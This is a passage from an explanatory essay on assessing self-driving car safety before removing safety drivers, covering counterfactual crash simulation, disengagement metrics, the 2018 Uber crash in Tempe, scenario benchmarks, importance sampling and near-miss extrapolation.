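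Retraining the main software can change the monitor's success rate even if the monitor stays the same. Zhao, Robu and colleagues point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2020) that this rate depends on which failures the learned software produces. Suppose the software makes 100 dangerous mistakes over some distance and the monitor catches 99. An update then removes 90 mistakes, all of which the monitor would have caught. The monitor now catches 9 of the remaining 10, and the car is no safer than before because one mistake still gets through. A worse update could add mistakes that the monitor can't catch.

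A verified monitor can therefore justify high confidence about particular hazards, such as driving into a stationary object. It can justify 90% confidence in the whole vehicle only if other evidence shows that those hazards account for nearly all the fatal mistakes the software might make.

Experts will have to make up the difference with judgement. Salako and Muhammad recommend eliciting it with formal methods, which were used in American nuclear risk assessments. Experts review the evidence and say, for example, how much a particular failure would surprise them. There is no correct prior to discover, so the aim is to make the experts' reasoning open and limit bias. If several values remain defensible, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for each.

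The company has an interest in the number chosen, because choosing 90% over 50% saves 204 million miles, or more than nine years of driving for RAND's fleet of 100 cars. Assessors who do not depend on the launch should therefore set the number before they see the road results.

Assessors could also make a weaker claim in which they have more confidence. Strigini (2025) calls this a "backup" argument in workshop slides. Suppose assessors are 90% confident that the car meets its goal and know nothing else. In the worst case, there is a 10% chance that the car is dangerous enough to kill someone almost immediately. If they are also 99% confident that it causes no more than one death per ten million miles, the chance of a death in the first 100,000 miles is at most about 1.1%. A backup claim limits the risk of the first driverless miles, but Strigini notes that it stops helping after a while.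 *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) similarly argues that, for a new aircraft, prior confidence and flight tests need to support only the first few months of service with a small fleet.

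## What miles with a safety driver measure

The crash record from supervised testing reflects both the vehicle and the safety driver, but the calculations so far treat every test mile as evidence about the vehicle alone.

Suppose the vehicle alone would have *r* crashes per million miles, and the driver prevents a share *s* of them. The company observes a rate of (1 − *s*)*r*, so the rate to expect without the driver is

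*r* = observed rate / (1 − *s*)

If the safety driver prevents 80% of crashes, the vehicle would crash five times as often without the driver. The multiple rises to 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%, so a small error in *s*, the share of crashes prevented, can greatly change the estimated crash rate.

The same correction applies to a record with no deaths. If safety drivers were aboard for all of RAND's 275 million miles and prevented 95% of fatal crashes, those miles would show only that the driverless death rate is at most twenty times the human rate. Showing that it is no higher than the human rate would take 5.5 billion supervised miles, or 250 years for RAND's fleet of 100 cars. If the company has no estimate of *s*, the supervised record sets no useful limit on the driverless rate.

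The value of *s* is hard to measure because a prevented crash shows up only as a takeover, and most takeovers happen in situations that would have ended harmlessly anyway. The company can't defensibly tell its drivers not to intervene on a public road. It could plant faults on a closed track and count how many the drivers catch, but drivers who expect a test probably watch more closely than they do in the fifth hour of an ordinary shift. *s* also depends on where the employee sits, so a company that moves its employee to the passenger seat or a following car can't reuse the old figure.

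### Simulating what would have happened

Engineers can estimate how many crashes the safety driver prevented by simulating what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) applies this method to 6.1 million miles that Waymo drove with a safety driver around Phoenix in 2019.

They start from the log of the takeover, which contains the car's position, speed, acceleration and sensor data. They feed the log to the version of the driving software that was running at the time and let it carry on for a few seconds as if the driver had done nothing. A newer version could make the results look too good, because Waymo had since used these same takeovers to improve the software.

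The engineers then compare the car's simulated path with the recorded paths of everyone nearby. If two paths overlap, a collision may have been what would have happened without the safety driver, but the overlap can also be an artefact. Suppose the software starts to slow for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and keeps up the speed, so the car behind never has to brake. In the simulation the Waymo car slows down, but the car behind still follows its recorded path and hits it.

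Where paths overlap, the engineers therefore replace the other person's recorded behaviour with a model of how people avoid collisions. The modelled driver takes some time to respond to the unexpected event, then brakes or swerves within human limits. Waymo uses different models for groups such as pedestrians, cyclists and truck drivers, and calibrates them on real crashes and near-crashes. If the paths still meet, the engineers estimate the likely injuries from the object involved and the speed and angle of the impact.

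Waymo's cars had 20 real contacts, one of them during the study's 65,000 driverless miles. The simulations added 27 contacts that the safety drivers had prevented. Many were trivial, since the study counts even a pedestrian walking into a stopped car. Apart from the driverless contact, 19 contacts happened with a safety driver, and 46 would have happened without one. So *s* was 27/46, or 59%, and the vehicle alone would have had about 2.4 times as many contacts as it had under supervision.

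The average conceals large differences between types of contact:

| Type of contact, supervised miles only | Real outcome | Simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 13 | 2 |
| Angled (crossing or turning vehicles) | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe, same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist hitting the car | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 17 | 29 |

(Two of the simulated outcomes replace real contacts that would have been worse without the takeover.)

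The safety drivers could do little to stop other cars from hitting them from behind, but they prevented at least 12 of the 15 angled collisions. Angled collisions are more dangerous, making up about a quarter of fatal crashes on comparable American roads, while rear-end collisions make up about 5%. Two supervised contacts were severe enough to set off an airbag in either vehicle, and without the driver there would have been seven, or 3.5 times as many. Multiplying the whole record by 2.4 would therefore underestimate the number of these severe crashes, although seven events are too few to estimate that ratio precisely.

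### Errors in the simulation

Each step can introduce errors. The sensor recordings come from the path the car actually took, so they become less realistic as the simulated path moves away from it. Stopping the simulation after a few seconds limits this problem but can miss later trouble, such as a collision with a car that has stopped across a junction.

The models of other people are probably the largest source of error. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how the company uses these simulations to compare expected driverless crash rates with human benchmarks, and lists people's reactions to the vehicle as an area of research. The model in the Phoenix study gives a single response to each situation, but real people vary. Suppose that in 1,000 takeovers the driver behind would have had to brake. If the modelled driver always stops in time, the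 simulation adds no collisions. If 1% of the real drivers had been looking at their phones and hadn't stopped in time, there would have been ten collisions, which is a lot compared with 27.

Simulation can also overstate how bad a collision would have been. In the simulated head-on collision, another car was driving on the wrong side of the road late at night. Schwall and colleagues assumed that its driver was too impaired or tired to react, so in the simulation that car hit the stationary Waymo car at 29 mph. A real driver might have swerved at the last moment.

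The severity estimates cover only the first impact, so they would underestimate the harm in the roughly 5% of fatal collisions between vehicles where a later impact is worse. None of the 47 real or simulated contacts reached the two highest of the four severity classes, but one was close enough that a slightly higher impact speed could have put it there.

Even if every simulation were right, the study would provide little evidence about severe crashes. By the rule of three, driving 6.1 million miles without one shows only that they happen less than about once every two million miles. Schwall and colleagues agree that this is too little driving to draw meaningful conclusions about them.

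The driverless miles offered a small check on the simulations. At 46 contacts per 6.1 million miles, Waymo should have expected about 0.5 contacts in its 65,000 driverless miles, and it had one. But the lower rate in the supervised record also gave an 18% chance of at least one contact, so the result hardly distinguishes between the two rates.

### Why disengagement counts mislead

Counting disengagements, the switches from automated to human control, is much easier than simulating what each one prevented. But in the Phoenix data, more than 99.9% of disengagements would not have led to any contact. With 27 prevented contacts, this implies at least 27,000 disengagements. Waymo's count includes switches for any reason, while California's reporting rules at the time used a narrower definition, so "disengagement" can mean different things in different datasets.

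The number of takeovers depends heavily on what a company tells its drivers. Suppose two companies have identical vehicles. One tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel any doubt, and they do so 50 times in 10,000 miles. The other tells its drivers to wait until a collision looks likely, and they take over five times in the same distance. The second company appears ten times better, although its tests are more dangerous because its drivers have less time to act.

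Adding easy miles also raises the average distance between takeovers, even if the vehicle has not improved. Suppose a vehicle needs a takeover every 1,000 miles in the city and every 100,000 miles on the motorway. After 10,000 city miles, it has had ten takeovers. If the company adds 90,000 motorway miles, the total rises to about 11, and the average distance between takeovers goes from 1,000 miles to about 9,200.

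Zhao and colleagues describe errors that can make the count too high or too low. A driver may take over because the ride is uncomfortable or because an unfamiliar traffic pattern looks alarming. A dangerous situation is not counted if neither the driver nor the software notices it and nothing happens.

Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of several companies' road tests in which disengagements per mile fell as cumulative mileage grew. In earlier work, they fitted software reliability models to 51 months of Waymo's data and found them useful for forecasting later disengagements. They nevertheless argue against basing safety claims on this decline in disengagements. As the software improves, drivers may trust it more and watch it less, and may take over less often partly because they notice fewer dangers. Rewarding a low count also encourages companies to reduce takeovers instead of risk.

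They also argue that a downward trend doesn't mean every update is an improvement. Suppose eleven monthly updates each reduce dangerous mistakes by 10%, and the twelfth, which the company is about to send out without a driver, triples them. A model fitted to the first eleven would predict another 10% reduction, and would keep predicting low rates until new failures appeared in the data.

Zhao and colleagues think the trend in takeovers could help set the prior confidence for their conservative Bayesian method. The company would first have to remove unnecessary takeovers from its log and add the dangers that everyone missed. It would also have to show that forecasts the model made with, say, 99% confidence came true about 99% of the time, which few people have checked for such models. For now, the counts are more useful for planning tests and finding near misses to study. Waymo adds disengagements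 to a library of scenarios for testing later software, which is valuable regardless of the number of takeovers.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The ADS was driving, and a safety driver was behind the wheel. The official account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

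The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded its record of her movements, so it could not predict her path. Its designers also had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The system did not determine that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to then delay emergency braking for one second, in case the alarm was false and to let the driver take over. After that second, the system could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limit, and its design did not allow hard braking just to make an impact less severe.

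This left everything to the driver, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

A driver who looks away 34% of the time will miss roughly a third of the mistakes that develop and end within a few seconds. A company that assumed its drivers caught 95% of them would underestimate the number they missed by a factor of about seven.

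The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. Uber had earlier cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. It filmed the driver but rarely reviewed the recordings. It had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in the woman's movements. Its braking system prevented the collision in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulations assumed ideal sensors.

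Uber's fleet had already driven this 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles, and its drivers told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing in the middle of a block. Presumably the drivers had responded or the people had got out of the way. The software still had no provision for such pedestrians when a driver failed to look.

In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) argued against blaming the driver, because we should expect someone supervising alone to lapse. This does not excuse watching television at the wheel, but a company that can predict some of its drivers will lapse has to design the test so that one lapse does not kill anyone.

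### Watching a system that rarely fails

Research on attention suggests that Tempe was an extreme case of a common problem. *When Context Dominates* (2026), a study of takeovers in semi-automated driving, cites evidence that long periods of passive monitoring reduce vigilance, slow reactions and raise the risk of a crash when the automation fails. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), a review, describes the worst case as a failure that occurs without a warning. It also finds that drivers who keep their eyes on the road may still not respond in time. A camera that tracks the driver's gaze could have caught the phone use in Tempe, but it might not catch a driver who is looking at the road while thinking about something else.

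Much of this research concerns ordinary motorists, and trained safety drivers may do better. Schwall and colleagues expect Waymo's drivers to avoid collisions better than people driving normally, because the company selects them for good driving records, monitors them for drowsiness and lets them concentrate on watching. That is plausible, but training alone does not guarantee this. Uber's driver had completed a three-week programme and later refresher classes.

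*Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Osyk, 2019) sets out what a company should have to show before testing in public with a safety driver. The driver must be alert, be able to respond in time, and handle the failure correctly after taking over. The vehicle must also fail in ways that a human can supervise.

The requirement about how the vehicle fails is easy to overlook, but fewer failures may make testing less safe. A driver who has seen nothing go wrong for weeks may be less alert than one who has to correct the car every few minutes. The table uses invented numbers to show how this can affect a supervised record, assuming that every mistake the driver misses causes a crash.

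| Stage of development | Dangerous mistakes per million miles | Share the driver catches | Crashes per million miles with the driver | How much worse without the driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1,000 | 99.9% | 1 | 1,000 times |
| Improving | 100 | 97% | 3 | 33 times |
| Good | 10 | 80% | 2 | 5 times |
| Mature | 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 2 times |

The vehicle becomes ten times better at each stage, but its supervised record first gets three times worse. The mature vehicle's record is only twice as good as the early vehicle's, although the early vehicle would be a thousand times more dangerous than the mature one if both drove unsupervised. A company that estimated *s* perfectly at one stage and applied it at the next would still badly misjudge the vehicle.

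In this example, testing poses the greatest risk to the public in the middle stages, when the vehicle still makes mistakes fairly often but the driver has begun to relax. Koopman and Osyk expect the same pattern, so a company should supervise its drivers more closely as the vehicle improves. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) proposes one way to do this, a monitor that combines driver and vehicle data to measure attention and trigger warnings. After the Tempe crash, Uber began to monitor its drivers' attention in real time and put a second employee back in the car.

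### The risk of keeping the driver

Supervised testing therefore puts the public at some risk, as the commentary *Safety Drivers for Robocars* admits. It compares the practice to letting teenagers learn to drive on public roads beside an adult. The comparison is fair in that society already tolerates imperfect drivers under imperfect supervision. But a beginner's frequent mistakes help keep the adult alert, whereas a fairly good ADS may go weeks without a mistake.

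A safety driver can also cause a crash by intervening. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test vehicles in automated mode. In one, the driver took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle, steered away and hit a parked car, though that may well have been better than a head-on collision.

If drivers cause *d* crashes per million miles, the supervised rate is (1 − *s*)*r* + *d*. Keeping the driver reduces crashes only while *sr*, the number the driver prevents, is greater than *d*. Suppose the driver prevents half of the vehicle's crashes and causes one every ten million miles. The driver then makes the car safer if the vehicle alone would crash more than once every five million miles, and more dangerous if it would crash less often. A company can't tell from its supervised crash record alone whether its drivers are reducing crashes, because that also depends on *s* and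 *d*.

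## Evidence that does not wait for rare crashes

Fatal crashes are too rare for a company to measure their rate before it removes the safety driver, but it can study the events that lead up to them. People run red lights or step out from behind parked vans far more often than fatal crashes occur, and engineers can recreate these events in a simulator as often as they like. It is hard to estimate from the results how often the vehicle will hurt someone.

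### Comparing the ADS with an attentive driver

In scenario-based testing, engineers put the ADS through a list of situations that each specify the road, the other people on it and how they move. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the tests Waymo ran before it began driverless rides in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. The tests cover conflicts that somebody else starts and that require urgent braking or swerving.

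Waymo's engineers began with combinations of road users, manoeuvres and road layouts, and dropped those that could not occur in the ODD or could not lead to a conflict. They checked the list against crash databases, recordings of human crashes and near-crashes, and Waymo's own driving data. For San Francisco, they started with the scenarios for suburban Chandler, Arizona, and added ones needed for a dense city. For example, scenes with more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times as likely in San Francisco as in Chandler, so they added cases in which someone breaks out of a crowd into the car's path.

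Some collisions are unavoidable, so Waymo does not require the ADS to avoid every one. It compares the ADS with a model called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict", which represents a sober driver who is already looking at the danger. The model first calculates how long this driver takes to respond:

response time = *a* + *b* × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time is how long the surprising event takes to unfold. It is short when a car swerves and long when it drifts across. Researchers fitted the formula to recorded responses of human drivers. Once the modelled driver responds, the simulation tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and counts only the best outcome, whereas a real driver would have to choose without knowing which would work.

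Lowering *a* makes the modelled driver respond sooner, so the test is harder to pass. Waymo uses a lower value for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles. At 30 mph, responding a quarter of a second sooner shortens the stopping distance by 3.4 metres, which may be enough to stop before hitting someone.

No human driver performs at NIEON's level all the time, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, NIEON prevented 84% of the serious injury risk when it replaced the driver responding to someone else's mistake.

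The San Francisco and Phoenix evaluation used more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups, and 48% of them involved a pedestrian or cyclist. In each group, the ADS had to have no more collisions and no more serious injury events than NIEON. A collision between vehicles counted as a serious injury event if the predicted chance of a serious injury was at least 5%. The threshold was 10% for most people outside a car and 1.5% for child pedestrians. Waymo's ADS met the criterion.

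The scenarios are not weighted by how often they occur, so this result does not give a crash rate, and Kusano and colleagues do not claim that it does. Suppose NIEON collides in ten of a group's 100 scenarios and the ADS collides in five, so the ADS passes. If the ADS's five scenarios happen every week and NIEON's ten happen once a decade, the ADS will still crash more often on the road. One of the five could also be a collision that any attentive driver would easily avoid.

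A software change can also alter the benchmark's results. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new release braked early and hard where the previous one had braked lightly and passed close by. The number of simulated collisions rose, although the new behaviour was more cautious. The change also affected when NIEON began its evasive manoeuvre, so NIEON had more collisions too, and the ADS's result relative to NIEON worsened by only one collision. The comparison is therefore better at testing how the ADS responds to a conflict than whether it should have approached more slowly.

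### Checking the simulator

Waymo ran all these scenarios in simulation. Most used sensor data that staff had recorded on a closed track. They could stage a conflict there at a safe distance, then move the other road user closer in the simulation. For scenarios too dangerous to stage, a computer model generated the sensor data. The simulation delays each part of the driving software by nearly the longest time it takes on the road, so the simulated car does not react unrealistically fast.

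When Waymo repeated the evaluation about ten times with the same software, the collision scores usually varied by less than 1.5%. These consistent results could still be inaccurate, so before each driverless launch Waymo runs about 70 of the scenarios on a track. The simulator must produce at least as many collisions as the track tests do. In most runs, the simulated car must also be level with the real one or ahead of it, so that the simulation does not overstate how well the car brakes.

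The real car must be able to hit its target without hurting anyone, so these checks use soft dummies of pedestrians and cyclists, and they reveal little about high-speed collisions between vehicles. Even if the simulator and the track agreed in all 70 scenarios, they could still disagree in up to about 4% of similar ones by the rule of three, which would be more than 500 scenarios across the full set.

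### Scenario tests since 2022

Later research has tried to make the modelled driver more realistic. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) presents a single model of both when a driver responds and how. The modelled driver usually brakes without steering if there is enough room, and does both if there isn't. Its braking response times can be compared with those of real drivers. A model like this could replace NIEON's choice of the best manoeuvre in hindsight, which would make the benchmark more like a human driver but also easier to beat.

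Regulators have also adopted scenario tests. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, describe a United Nations framework that combines scenario tests with road tests, audits and monitoring after launch. European projects are linking separate scenario databases so a manufacturer can search them all for situations in its ODD. An existing UN regulation on automated lane keeping already prohibits the system from causing reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. Its guidance includes a model of an attentive, competent driver, with set reaction times and braking, to separate preventable collisions from unavoidable ones. But a model for lane keeping does not cover the much wider range of conflicts a robotaxi meets in a city. Op den Camp and de Gelder still consider what a competent human could prevent an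 important research topic.

Outsiders can now run such tests without the manufacturer's help. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues tested Autoware, an open-source ADS, on 14 basic skills such as merging into a roundabout. They graded the difficulty of each case by how hard the car had to brake compared with human drivers in similar situations. A single collision meant failing a skill, and Autoware passed six of the 14. In simulated unprotected left turns, it collided in only about 7 of 273 runs, so it could easily have passed a shorter test.

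The team's 95% confidence in a pass depends on the assumption that if the car handles one case, it will also handle cases with slightly different speeds and distances. Betschinske and colleagues report that this assumption does not hold in general. A slight increase in a pedestrian's speed may cross a threshold in the software and turn a comfortable stop into a collision, and tests on either side of the threshold may not reveal it.

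### Making dangerous situations more common

Estimating a crash rate requires knowing how often each scenario occurs, which Waymo's scenario tests leave out. Op den Camp and de Gelder calculate risk by multiplying that frequency by the chance that the scenario ends in a crash and by the harm the crash would do, then adding up the results for all scenarios. A simulator could estimate this risk by reproducing ordinary traffic for hundreds of millions of miles, but nearly all of those miles would be uneventful.

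Importance sampling avoids most of the uneventful miles. Engineers make dangerous situations more common in the simulation, then give each crash less weight to compensate. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of situation *x* in real traffic and *q*(*x*) its probability in the simulation. After *n* simulated trials, the estimated crash rate is

*R* ≈ (1/*n*) × Σ *c*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

where *c*(*x*) is 1 if the trial ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. On average, this gives the same answer as simulating ordinary traffic, provided that *q* is above zero wherever a crash is possible.

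Suppose another car cuts in dangerously close once every 10,000 miles, and the ADS crashes in 1% of these cut-ins and never otherwise. It therefore crashes once per million miles, and an ordinary simulation would need about 100 million miles to produce 100 crashes. If the engineers put a cut-in into every second mile, 20,000 miles contain 10,000 cut-ins and produce the same 100 crashes, so the simulation is 5,000 times shorter. Each crash is then weighted by the real frequency of cut-ins divided by the simulated frequency, which is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The weighted crashes add up to 0.02, and dividing by 20,000 miles gives the true rate of one crash per million miles.

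*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) applied the method to human drivers changing lanes in front of an automated vehicle, using an automatic search to find the best way to distort the drivers' behaviour. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) extended it to whole streams of traffic. The simulated drivers behave normally most of the time but learn when a dangerous manoeuvre would challenge the ADS most.

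Liu and colleagues used this approach to estimate Autoware's crash rate, and claim that it speeds up testing by orders of magnitude. Autoware drove about 3,500 simulated laps of a Michigan test site with roundabouts and traffic lights. They estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate of 3 per million miles.

That result is useful, but it is a poor test of the claimed speed-up, because the method is most valuable for vehicles close to launch and Autoware was nowhere near launch. At Autoware's crash rate, an ordinary simulation would produce a crash about every 330 miles, and 32,000 miles would be enough to estimate the rate to within 20%. For an ADS as safe as a human driver, the same precision would need 32 million miles.

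The sampler may also help less with a good ADS, because it relies on a guess about which situations are dangerous. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases this guess on a model of human driving. If the ADS makes mistakes that no human would, such as braking for a shadow, the model gives the sampler no basis for making the situations that trigger them more common. The estimate remains correct on average, but the simulation may finish without the mistake ever occurring.

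### When the assumed frequencies are wrong

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of *p*(*x*). If cut-ins in the example actually happen once every 5,000 miles, the crash rate is two per million miles, but the simulation will still give an estimate of one. Running it for longer reduces the random error in the estimate but does not correct this mistake. If cut-ins cause only 30% of the estimated crashes, doubling their frequency raises the total by 30%.

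Errors can also multiply, because a dangerous situation usually consists of several actions in a row and the simulation multiplies their probabilities. If each of ten actions is 10% more likely than the model assumes, the whole sequence is 2.6 times as likely as the model calculates.

Recorded traffic contains too few crashes to supply these frequencies directly. Liu and colleagues therefore give each simulated driver a small chance of overlooking a nearby vehicle for a while, and adjust the chances of this error until the simulated crashes resemble real ones. Simulated human drivers then had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. The match is encouraging, but it would be stronger evidence if the simulation had not been tuned to crash statistics.

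Matching the human crash rate does not guarantee the right answer for an ADS either. Suppose drivers run a red light into someone's path once every 10,000 miles, and the other driver avoids a collision 99% of the time. The result is one crash per million miles. If drivers do it once every 1,000 miles and the other driver avoids a collision 99.9% of the time, the crash rate is the same. But an ADS that avoids 95% of these collisions would have five crashes per million miles in the first case and 50 in the second. To tell the two cases apart, the company needs data on how often people make mistakes that don't lead to a crash.

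Liu and colleagues also gave Autoware the true positions of surrounding objects, so their estimate excludes crashes caused by failing to detect something. They list this as a limitation, along with the difficulty of modelling people. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* describes a simulator designed to reproduce real crash rates, types and severities, and adds that people may drive differently around an automated vehicle. If motorists learn that robotaxis always yield, they may cut in more often, and cut-in frequencies measured before the launch would then be too low.

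### Working backwards from frequent events

Road data can provide estimates too, if the company counts something more common than injuries. ISO 21448 shows how to do this with a chain of probabilities. Suppose a company will accept one injury per 100 million miles from its cars braking for no reason. Suppose also that another car is following closely in 10% of these cases, its driver fails to stop in 5% of those, and 20% of the resulting collisions injure someone. Then one false braking in 1,000 causes an injury, so the company can accept one false braking per 100,000 miles. It can support a claim that its cars meet this limit with 300,000 miles without a false braking. If it counted injuries instead, it would need 300 million miles without an injury.

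The saving depends on the three percentages. If the following driver fails to stop in 20% of cases, the company has accepted four times as many injuries as it intended. Betschinske and colleagues note that such probabilities can depend on the system under test. An ADS that brakes harder than people do gives the driver behind less time to react, so figures from human-driven cars may be too low.

A similar calculation applies to backup sensors. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss one pedestrian in 10,000 and fail independently, both will miss the same pedestrian only once in 100 million encounters. No road test could measure that rate directly, but engineers could calculate it from separate tests of each sensor. However, if 1% of the camera's misses happen in conditions that also blind the scanner, such as dense fog, both will fail about once in a million encounters, 100 times as often.

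### From near misses to collisions

Near misses are a natural event to study because they happen more often than crashes. One common measure is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. A gap of two seconds is fairly comfortable, and a gap of zero is a collision. Extreme value methods use the pattern of small gaps to estimate how often the gap will reach zero.

The company first chooses a threshold, say two seconds, and collects every encounter with a smaller gap. It then fits a curve to them. A standard choice gives the share of these encounters that come at least *y* seconds closer than the threshold:

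*S*(*y*) = (1 + *ξy*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

Here *σ* sets how quickly closer encounters become rarer, and the shape *ξ* sets whether the decline slows or speeds up. When *ξ* is zero, the decline is exponential. Multiplying *S*(2) by the number of encounters under two seconds gives the expected number of collisions.

Suppose that in 100,000 miles the company records 1,000 gaps under 2 seconds, 100 under 1.5 seconds, ten under 1 second and one under half a second. Each half second makes an encounter ten times rarer, so it should expect 0.1 collisions over that distance, or one per million miles. It has learned this without having a collision. But keeping the same *σ* and changing the shape slightly gives very different answers:

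| Shape *ξ* | Predicted collisions per million miles |
|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 15 |

A sample of 1,000 encounters is too small to reliably distinguish the first three shapes, even though their predictions differ by a factor of more than 100.

The method has nevertheless done well in some studies. According to Betschinske and colleagues, Åsljung and co-workers applied it to ordinary driving data and predicted collision rates consistent with traffic statistics, using much less driving than a direct count would need. But their results depended heavily on their choice of closeness measure. Betschinske and colleagues consider the approach very promising, but found no established criteria for choosing the measure.

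More seriously, the curve is valid only if collisions are closer versions of near misses. That assumption is reasonable when an ADS detects a pedestrian and brakes a little late, because on a worse day it might brake later still. It fails when the ADS does not detect the pedestrian at all, because the car then drives normally until it hits someone, with no series of shrinking gaps beforehand. If the company measures gaps with the car's own sensors, the data will also omit any pedestrian whom the ADS fails to detect and narrowly misses.

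Minor crashes have the same weakness as a predictor of deaths. They are useful if the same mistakes cause both minor and fatal crashes, and the ratio between the two is stable. But most contacts during Waymo's supervised driving in Phoenix were rear-end collisions, which cause relatively few deaths, so halving them would be weak evidence that fatal crashes at junctions had become less likely.

A company can test part of the link between near misses and deaths by using near misses to predict minor collisions and then checking the prediction. If it predicts 20 collisions and 60 occur, the method has failed. If 22 occur, the method may work for minor collisions, but extending it to deaths is a further extrapolation that no small fleet can check.

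### Situations nobody listed

All these methods start from situations or measurements that somebody has chosen. ISO 21448 therefore divides scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. A pedestrian against low sun is a known hazardous scenario if engineers have found that the camera performs poorly in it. They can then change the design or limit the ODD, and test the result. If nobody has thought of low sun, the scenario is unknown and hazardous, and the company can only search for it. The standard recommends exploring real roads and testing fleets over long periods, and requires monitoring after release.

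A company can use the search to estimate how much remains to be found. If a type of situation arises once every million miles on average, a fleet has a 5% chance of not meeting it in three million miles. If there are 1,000 such types, the fleet will probably miss about 50. The company does not know how many types exist, but it can track how often new ones appear. A standard estimate of the chance that the next event will be of a new type, due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the total number of events. If 100 of 400 dangerous events are the only ones of their type, that chance is about 25%.

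In Waymo's collision avoidance study, Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 conflicts from supervised driving that would have ended in a collision in simulation, and found that 106 of them (25%) were missing from the scenario database. They take this as a sign that the database already covered most situations. But a quarter is a large share for a database with thousands of entries, and only a lower share in later batches would show that the gaps were closing.

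The share also depends on what counts as new. Of the 106 missing events, 46 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unfamiliar ways. A coarser list with a single entry for "vehicle pulls out" would have counted them all as known, without making the ADS any better at handling them. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for choosing test cases from a very large set of human driving data so that they represent ordinary driving and also cover rare, risky cases. The method makes better use of recorded situations but cannot supply ones that were never recorded.

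The most serious objection to relying on lists is that the remaining risk may be spread over a very large number of situations. If there were 10,000 types, each occurring once every billion miles, such as a mattress falling from a van in a tunnel, together they would occur once every 100,000 miles. If one in 1,000 of these events killed somebody, they would cause one death per 100 million miles, close to the human rate. In ten million miles, a fleet would meet about 100 of the 10,000 types, and even if engineers fixed all of those perfectly, they would remove only 1% of the risk. Nearly every such event would be of a new type, which would at least warn engineers that many more remained undiscovered.

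Nobody knows how much of the real risk has this form. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of automated vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, and argue that testers should not concentrate on rare cases. The figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because most driving takes place in ordinary conditions. Most crashes would therefore happen there even if unusual conditions were several times as dangerous per mile. Most crashes are also minor, and fatal crashes may follow a different pattern.

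Simulated traffic can uncover some failures that nobody had listed. In the Michigan simulation, Autoware stopped permanently in a small roundabout whenever an entering car reached a particular position beside it. The team reported the fault, and Autoware's developers fixed it. But a simulator can only combine what its designers put in, so one that contains only cars will never produce a situation with a loose horse on the road.

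A company can also reduce the risk without listing every situation, by making the vehicle slow down for anything it does not recognise. This requires the vehicle to detect when something is unfamiliar, which engineers can test with objects they left out of its training. Betschinske and colleagues still expect some dependence on road testing, because engineers need driving data to check whether their scenarios cover the situations that occur on the road. Even a few million supervised miles can reveal many situations that nobody thought to simulate.

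## The safety case and the release review

A company about to remove the safety driver has results from simulated conflicts, track tests, supervised miles and analyses of what might break. It cannot add most of these together, because the number of collisions in a set of chosen scenarios is not a rate per mile, and an engineer's finding that the brakes have a working backup is not a number. A safety case connects such results through an argument. It divides a claim about the vehicle into smaller claims that are specific enough to test, attaches evidence to each, and states the assumptions on which the evidence depends.

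### A fragment of a safety case

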